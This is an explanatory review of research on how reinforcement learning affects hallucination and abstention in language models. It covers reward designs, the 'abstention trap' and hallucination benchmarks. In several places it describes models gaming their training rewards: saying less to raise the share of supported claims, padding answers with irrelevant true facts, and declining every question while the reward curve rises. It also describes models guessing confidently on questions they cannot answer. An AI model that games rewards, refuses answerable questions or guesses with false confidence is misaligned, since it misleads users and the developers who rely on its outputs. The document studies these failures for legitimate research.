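The pretraining theorem is sound, but it doesn't show how much an RL stage adds. The argument about evaluations has weaker support, because it shows which behaviour scores best but not that models adopt it for that reason. The 2025 paper contains no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucination. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause the problem. They affect models through developers, who choose training data, rewards and saved copies of a model partly by benchmark score. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference tuning has reduced some hallucinations, so the incentive can't be decisive. They accept that sorting responses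 into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and treats trivial and dangerous errors alike.

A revised version appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It proposes telling the model how a test penalises errors.

### Evidence that guessing increases

The public debate started with figures from OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). The company tested three reasoning models on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The last column below is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

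| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 was right more often than the older o1 but also wrong twice as often. OpenAI doesn't say whether the hallucination rate counts all questions or only attempted ones. If it counts all questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1. If it counts only attempted questions, o3 still answered more often, at about 88% against 56%. OpenAI attributes the results to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

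We can't conclude from these figures that reinforcement learning was responsible, because o1 and o3 may differ in many other ways. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

A month later, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a controlled test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before and after training, they gave the models problems that have no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after. After training, no model refused more than 16% of the problems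 in any set.

One example asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The original problem says that the list starts at 1. The example omits that condition, so the answer can't be determined, but a trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Because Shi and colleagues tested the same models before and after training, their result is better evidence about the training's effect than OpenAI's comparison. However, they counted only "I don't know" inside a box as a refusal, so they missed responses that pointed out the missing condition in other words. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded refusals on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the same test word problems. The fall in refusals therefore comes from which responses the training rewards and isn't an unavoidable effect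 of reinforcement learning.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more widely, with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The paper's main result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average across two models, DeepSeek's R1-distilled Llama and s1.1. Their developers fine-tuned both on written reasoning, and neither had its own RL stage, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

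In the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested copies of Tülu 3 saved at each stage of its training. Fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details, and the RLVR stage then reduced it. The pattern was the same at 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model labeled which answers were abstentions. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on answers from two models without reasoning training, so small changes between stages could partly reflect grading errors.

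They also varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With a higher limit, the model solved more problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. If so, models fail partly because of how they turn doubt into an answer, and training may be able to correct that without adding knowledge.

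### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, offer a different explanation, based on how learning proceeds under a 0-or-1 reward.

- **Unstable updates.** If a model is right with probability p, most rollouts earn nothing and a rare success causes a large update. In a simple version of the algorithm, the typical variation in the update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average size. That ratio is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%.
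- **Forced variety.** To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep trying unlikely ones, and many of those are false.
- **Confident dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so nothing pushes it towards a different one.

The last cause is real and is the same problem as a unanimous group in GRPO, but it explains only why training leaves old errors in place, not why it would create new ones. The second cause fits poorly with RL training, which usually makes answers less varied. None of the three involves abstention, so they can't account for the loss of refusals that Shi and colleagues measured.

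Li and Ng's comparisons of existing models are also mixed. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of their hallucination tests, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three. Several of their other "reasoning models" were distilled and had no RL stage. On HaluEval, where a model picks the factual answer from two candidates, the smallest distilled model they report chose correctly 11.6% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so many of its responses probably failed for some reason other than choosing the wrong answer, such as an unreadable format. Li and Ng go on to reward factually correct reasoning steps.

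### Evidence that a full pipeline helps

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared reasoning models with related models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of easier trivia questions, and grouped the results by training method. All four models trained with both fine-tuning on written reasoning and RL improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Models with only one of those stages mostly did worse. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had RL without the fine-tuning, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

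Some of those losses didn't come from false statements. DeepMath-Zero, another RL-only model, got stuck repeating the same flawed idea in 14.7% of its wrong TriviaQA responses, sometimes without reaching an answer. This repetition can explain at most about half of its 20-point drop, even if the model would otherwise have answered all those questions correctly.

The gains from the full pipeline are hard to attribute to RL. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues switched the reasoning mode on and off in the same model, which measures the benefit of writing out reasoning, not of training. The starting model for the 9-billion-parameter GLM model was unavailable, so they used a related chat model as the baseline. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning had also included factual answers. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no models and couldn't control for such differences.

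They also measured only correct answers, so an abstention lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer does. By that measure, o3 hallucinates less than o1 on PersonQA, although it gave twice as many wrong answers.

Their evidence on calibration is more informative, because it compares how consistently a model gives an answer with how often that answer is right. The average gap between the two fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the larger GLM model after the full pipeline, and rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. A further experiment, meant to show that partial pipelines destroy a model's internal signal of uncertainty, is less reliable because nine of its ten published accuracy figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table.

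### How both results can be true

Li and Ng and Yao and colleagues both compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and their results point in opposite directions:

| Test | What counts as success | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A correct short answer | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | A correct short answer | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | An answer the grader considers truthful | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA | The same, in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% |
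| HaluEval | Choosing the factual answer from two | 70.6% | 51.8% |

A model that guesses more often can score higher on the first two tests, where abstaining scores zero, and lower on the next two, where a cautious reply can count as truthful. More guessing could therefore explain both results, but not the result on HaluEval, where both models have to choose an answer. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps.

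The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of question. Reasoning can fix some errors, such as miscounted letters. Kalai and colleagues report that when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while R1 spelled the word out and found one. Reasoning helps much less with a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data. How often a single model abstains also varies between tests. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that MiMo-7B-RL, an RL-trained model, was neither right nor wrong on 2% of TriviaQA questions but on 47% of SimpleQA questions. It refused 40.6% of Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems, while Qwen3-4B, another reasoning model, refused 5.5%.

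How far abstention can fall depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned model that refuses 30% of impossible problems can become much less likely to abstain, while a base model that almost always answers already has an abstention rate near zero. Later training stages may restore some caution, so a finished product can abstain more than it did just after RLVR.

The evidence suggests that RLVR on problems that all have answers tends to make models abstain less on questions they can't answer. But a finished reasoning model won't necessarily make more false statements, since other training may improve its recall or reward it for admitting doubt.

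### What 2026 models add

The before-and-after results from Shi and colleagues and from Tülu 3 involve models first released in 2024. Evidence on newer models comes from comparing products. In April 2026, DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than competing models on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, but also gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often. This resembles the o3 result, although the competing models came from other companies.

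GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for reasoning, accepted more nonsensical questions than the standard version on the BullshitBench test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning doesn't improve abstention. Peter Gostev, who published the results, suspects that differences in later training explain why some companies' models resist such questions better.

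GPT-6 Astra produced no supposed proofs of BrokenArXiv's false conjectures, so extensive RL training can go together with reliable abstention, at least in mathematics. None of these comparisons isolates an RL stage, so they repeat the earlier patterns without confirming the cause. Confirming it would require testing a 2026 model just before and just after its RL stage.

### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

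A developer who has both copies of a model can run that test in four steps.

1. Collect new questions with known answers, including factual ones, and a second set with none. Removing a necessary condition from a solvable problem is a quick way to make the second set, but a person should check the results. When Shi and colleagues had o3-mini alter problems this way, about 13% of those they checked by hand weren't properly unanswerable.
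2. Give both models the same prompts, once with permission to say "I don't know" and once without it, since users rarely add such an instruction.
3. Sort the responses into correct, wrong and declined, with a separate count for those that ran out of space or never reached an answer. Accept any clear statement that the question can't be answered, and check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model by hand.
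4. Compare the two models question by question.

An invented example shows why the last step matters:

| Question set | Response | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answerable | Correct | 400 | 460 |
| 1,000 answerable | Wrong | 250 | 390 |
| 1,000 answerable | Declined | 350 | 150 |
| 200 unanswerable | Declined | 120 | 50 |
| 200 unanswerable | Answered anyway | 80 | 150 |

Accuracy has risen by six points and the error rate by 14. Suppose that, on the 650 questions the model answered before, it now gets 410 right instead of 400. It also answers 200 questions it used to decline, getting 50 right and 150 wrong. Most of the gain in accuracy then comes from answering more often, and only a quarter of those new answers are right.

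Some of those 50 answers might still reflect better recall. To find out, the developer can run both models again with an instruction to give a best guess on every question. If the earlier model now also gets about 460 right and the later one does no better, the RL stage mostly made the model more willing to answer. If the later model still gets many more right, it has become better at finding the answers, and its extra errors come from a separate fault in how it decides when to answer.

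## Rewarding a model for accuracy and for admitting ignorance

The simplest way to discourage guessing is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. With the usual reward, c is 0 and so is the threshold. If a model has a 5% chance of correctly naming the year of Emmy Noether's doctorate, the expected reward for guessing at c = 1 is −0.90.

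Developers can also keep the penalty at 1 and vary the reward a for abstaining. The threshold is then (1 + a)/2, so a = 0.5 also gives 75%. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to setting c = 3, because GRPO's normalization removes shifts and changes of scale. Subtracting 0.5 from the rewards +1, 0.5 and −1 and then doubling them gives +1, 0 and −3.

### What a three-way reward achieved

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used c = 1 with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. A larger Llama model marked the answers. The results on CRAG for the 8-billion-parameter Llama were:

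| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7 points. This is direct evidence that the usual reward increases guessing on factual questions. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings. With documents, it left the model 3.7 points less accurate than the right-or-wrong reward did, though the model still did better than before training. Qwen lost more accuracy under the three-way reward. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but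 its correct answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

A further experiment roughly tests the threshold formula. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, Llama declined another 9.7% of the questions. Its correct answers fell by 6.1 points and its wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers it withheld would have been right. The formula predicts between 50% and 75%. The result fits the formula less well when the reward is lowered to −0.5. The model answered another 8.6% of the questions and got only 13% of those right, whereas the formula predicts at least 25%. These are separate training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

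### How a model can learn to decline everything

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so even a slightly higher reward for abstaining than for answering wrongly can produce a large advantage. Suppose a wrong answer scores −c, an abstention scores 0, and six of eight rollouts are wrong while two abstain. With c = 1, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. With c = 0.01, the mean is −0.0075 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the advantages are the same. However small the difference in reward, each abstention gets the same advantage that a correct answer would get in a group with two correct answers and six wrong ones.

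The update should make "I don't know" more likely for a question the model can't answer. But it also changes weights that the model uses for questions it can answer, so "I don't know" becomes more likely for those too. Once all eight rollouts for a question abstain, the group produces no update, and the model can't learn that answering would have earned a higher reward.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained the same two models with the three-way reward on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Early in training, most of the groups that could teach the model about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped early on.

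Small changes in the reward can have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They set the penalty for wrong answers at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: declined | Qwen3 4B: correct | Qwen3 4B: declined |
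|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

The first row matches the formula's prediction, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining never does better. Granite's abstention in the last row looks like collapse, since it had been answering nearly half the questions correctly. Qwen was much less sensitive. Each test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

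A model may also fail to learn to abstain. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training, and the same kind of reward didn't teach it to abstain. RL can only reinforce abstentions that appear in the rollouts. Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" before RL can supply them, but Jha and colleagues found that too many such examples reduced accuracy, and RL didn't restore it.

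### Why the usual safeguards fail

GRPO's normalization isn't the only cause. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, reproduced the collapse with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia and tracked 500 easy questions, which the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of attempting these questions fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. The median stayed at 100% when the researchers removed only the hard questions' reward signal, which shows that this signal had taught the model to decline the easy questions.

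The drift penalty, which should keep a model close to its starting point, doesn't prevent this. In a simple model of one question, let s be the probability of answering. Training pushes the log-odds of answering, v, by

s(1 − s) × [ p(1 + c) − c − β(v − v₀) ]

where v₀ is the log-odds in the reference copy and β is the weight of the drift penalty. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both the incentive from the reward and the pull back towards the reference. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. As the model falls silent, the force that should restore it therefore fades too. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same study collapsed just as fast and stayed silent for about 6,000 steps before it began answering many of the questions again. That was a single run.

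A model that learns to decline every question can appear to be improving in the training log. With c = 1, a model that answers everything and is right 30% of the time averages a reward of −0.4, while one that declines everything averages 0, so the reward curve rises as the model stops answering. Developers therefore need to log the share of questions the model attempts, especially among those the starting model could answer.

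Che and colleagues also show that GRPO can cancel the effect of c, the penalty for a wrong answer. If seven rollouts abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of c, so training favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who sets c = 3 to prevent answers below 75% confidence would therefore be training a model that almost always abstains to answer at 60%. Discarding unanimous groups, as DAPO does, doesn't help, because the average push per rollout stays the same.

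In this analysis, collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. That may explain why Wei and colleagues avoided it. When given documents, their Llama model started at 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong, while the same model in Gao and colleagues' runs started at 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. Wei and colleagues also used c = 1, so normalization didn't move their threshold. Before training, a developer can check the starting model's average score on the training questions and, if it is negative, add easier questions or lower the penalty. Che and colleagues chose mixtures that met the condition for collapse. They also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so ordinary refusals might behave differently.

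### Using the group to decide when to abstain

Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. This rule alone would leave the trap in place, because in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, abstaining would still have an advantage of +1.73. They therefore train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which such a group produces no update. In the second, every question uses the new rule.

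They trained on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions and tested on others from the same set.

| Training | Llama 8B: correct | Llama 8B: wrong | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Three-way reward, c = 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

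After training with KARL, both models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Whether KARL beats the plain three-way reward depends on how much a wrong answer counts against the model. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, KARL does slightly better on Llama, with a net score of 26.0 against 23.4, but worse on Qwen, with 2.1 against 6.8. If a wrong answer counts three times as much, the three-way reward does better on both. KARL does better throughout on Gao and colleagues' own reliability score because that score also includes a penalty for declining often.

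The likely reason is that KARL encourages the model to answer even questions it usually gets wrong. If a single rollout in the group is correct, abstaining scores as badly as a wrong answer. The first stage also needs both kinds of reward. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward there, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-way reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the normalized advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. This discourages abstaining on easy questions. But in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73, so it would strengthen the incentive to abstain when every attempted answer is wrong. Trained on 656 CRAG questions, the method beat the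 plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 abstention datasets, which is close to what chance would produce. The study reports a single training run.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach makes the model answer every question and state its confidence. The developer can then decide which answers to withhold. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced, the reward is

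R = y − (q − y)²

Here, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If "1907" has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

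Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the correctness term y, an honest answer with 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, and the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with zero confidence. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one would still reward honest confidence but create the same problem, because an honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average and a deliberately wrong one would earn 0. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more than equal weight, because p² is nearly flat close to zero. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 5% adds only 0.0025 to the expected reward, compared with 0.0525 when correctness has double weight.

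Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that certainty would vary. They separately trained the base model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

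| Trained on | Reward | Same subject: accuracy | Same subject: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
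| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on the subjects used for training and greatly improved calibration. In both cases, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on other tests. The new reward seems to matter more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

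A model can have low calibration error even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right about 62% of the time on HotpotQA would look almost perfectly calibrated if it always stated 62% confidence. A better test is how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 69% of the time with RLCR and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with the right-or-wrong reward. Withholding the RLCR model's low-confidence answers would therefore remove many errors, but also some correct answers. RLCR alone doesn't withhold any answers.

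Its main practical advantage is that developers can set the threshold after training. They could use the same model to withhold medical answers below 90% confidence and trivia answers below 50%. It also avoids the collapse that comes from having the model choose between answering and abstaining during training. When Che and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of easier questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so their results don't show that stated confidence would work as well.

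### Rewards for long answers

A biography of Noether might contain 20 claims, so marking the whole answer as right, wrong or declined is too coarse. The usual alternative is to split the answer into separate claims, check each against documents and reward the share that the documents support. But a model can raise this share by saying less. A biography with 16 true claims out of 20 scores 80%, while one that says only that Noether was a mathematician scores 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding this share tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. If the reward also covers detail, a model can fill its answer with true facts that don't address the question. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts prepared in advance with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

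Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use an all-or-nothing check instead. A larger Qwen model compares the whole response with retrieved web pages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user requests that called for factual answers. For the larger model, they compared the result with a claim-by-claim reward:

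| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 54.7 |
| Claim-by-claim reward | 40.6% | 43.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 26.8% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how well responses would please a user. Training with the claim-by-claim reward sharply lowered the model's AlpacaEval score, and its answers became vaguer. The comparison doesn't seem to include a separate reward for relevance, which might have reduced these problems.

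The all-or-nothing reward mostly removed false statements. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the model declined 55.2% of questions, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues required the model to give its best guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

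A weakness of this reward is that "I don't know" scores 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts nothing. Unless the model is certain of its answer, it can expect a higher reward for saying "I don't know", and only the drift penalty discourages this. When that penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative responses. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of their general tests fell by more than 10%, so the finding that the model kept its other skills partly reflects when they chose to stop. The check can also miss errors, because a false claim passes if the retrieved pages don't mention the subject.

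### Rewards for the reasoning steps

If two rollouts both give the answer 1907, a reward for the final answer scores them equally, even if one includes the correct fact that Noether studied in Erlangen and the other includes a made-up degree from Paris. Li and Ng's method rewards factually correct reasoning steps, and KnowRL checks individual claims in the reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning gives the model credit for sound steps even when its answer is wrong, which should help on hard questions where correct answers are rare. It also requires reference material and many more checks, and a developer has to prevent the model from collecting rewards for true but irrelevant steps.

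In *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons to a draft answer, writes a judgement of whether that draft is reliable, and then answers or abstains. This avoids checking each step. The judgement earns +1 if it matches whether the draft is correct and −1 otherwise. As in KARL, abstaining earns a reward only when none of the group's 16 rollouts is correct.

On the MATH test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got 50.9% right and 32.6% wrong and declined the rest. The instruction-tuned version of the same model got 49.8% right and 50.2% wrong. The method therefore removed about a third of the wrong answers without lowering accuracy. The paper's headline reduction of 58–72% covers only wrong answers that the model had rated reliable, so it isn't a fall in the overall error rate.

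### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A model that learns caution on one set of questions can be too cautious on another. Gao and colleagues tested their Llama models, trained only on Natural Questions, on biomedical questions (BioASQ), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the share correct, then the share wrong.

| Test | Before training | Three-way reward | KARL |
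|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 55.8% / 43.9% | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% |
| GSM8K | 83.7% / 15.8% | 85.5% / 11.5% | 86.1% / 12.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.3% / 33.6% | 53.4% / 18.5% | 62.5% / 26.2% |

Errors fell on all three tests, but the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 16.8 points on BioASQ and 10.9 on the puzzles. The training data seems to matter too. After Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model on CRAG with the same three-way reward, its accuracy on Natural Questions without documents stayed at about 44%, while its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%.

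RL usually generalized better than fine-tuning on fixed labels. Wei and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which relabels the questions a model can't answer as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on them. On GSM8K, the resulting model declined 91.3% of problems, even though the starting model had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7%.

Recognising that a question has no answer is a different skill from recognising that one doesn't know the answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the first skill. It fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples, then ran GRPO on the mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30% of which are unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model received 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On an answerable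 one, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining, so the reward penalised declining even when the model couldn't solve the problem.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | Unanswerable questions declined | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-Test | Answerable questions declined | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-Test | Answerable questions correct | 48.8% | 57.2% |
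| Abstain-QA | Unanswerable questions declined | 30.0% | 40.1% |
| Abstain-QA | Answerable questions declined | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware | Unanswerable questions declined | 82.3% | 91.4% |

Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the training data, so the other two tests are better evidence of transfer. Gains on those two tests were about ten points, compared with 59 on Abstain-Test, which suggests that some of the learning transferred but much of it was specific to the kinds of question in training.

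Much of the gain on Abstain-Test also didn't require RL. Putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt raised its refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%, and fine-tuning alone raised them to 51.9%. RL added more refusals and better explanations. But including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones, which the comparison with the starting model doesn't show. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out, the model got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more than the final version, but declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. When they instead removed the penalty for needless refusals, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

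## Measuring hallucination on short factual questions

Most of the researchers who designed these rewards graded their own results, each on a different set of questions. A shared outside test makes models easier to compare. The simplest kind uses *closed-book questions*, which a model must answer without search or supplied documents. The question about Emmy Noether's doctorate would suit such a test because it has one short answer that won't change. A grader, usually another language model, compares each response with an answer key. It marks "1907" as correct, "1911" as wrong, and "I'm not sure" as an abstention.

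### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 questions written to be hard for its GPT-4 models. OpenAI included a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the answer key. OpenAI examined the mismatches and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

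SimpleQA's summary measure, the F-score, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the attempted ones:

F = 2c / (N + c + w)

Here, c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. The F-score still often rewards guessing. An extra guess with a chance p of being right raises F whenever p is above F/2, so a model with an F-score of 50% improves its score by guessing whenever it is more than 25% confident.

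In 2025, researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions based on SimpleQA. They had found wrong answers in the original answer key, near-duplicate questions and too many questions on some topics. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and rewrote the grader's instructions. Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, those errors account for few of the failures of a model that scores 40%, but nearly a third of the failures of one that scores 90%.

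### Questions and marking in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released a harder test in November 2025. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

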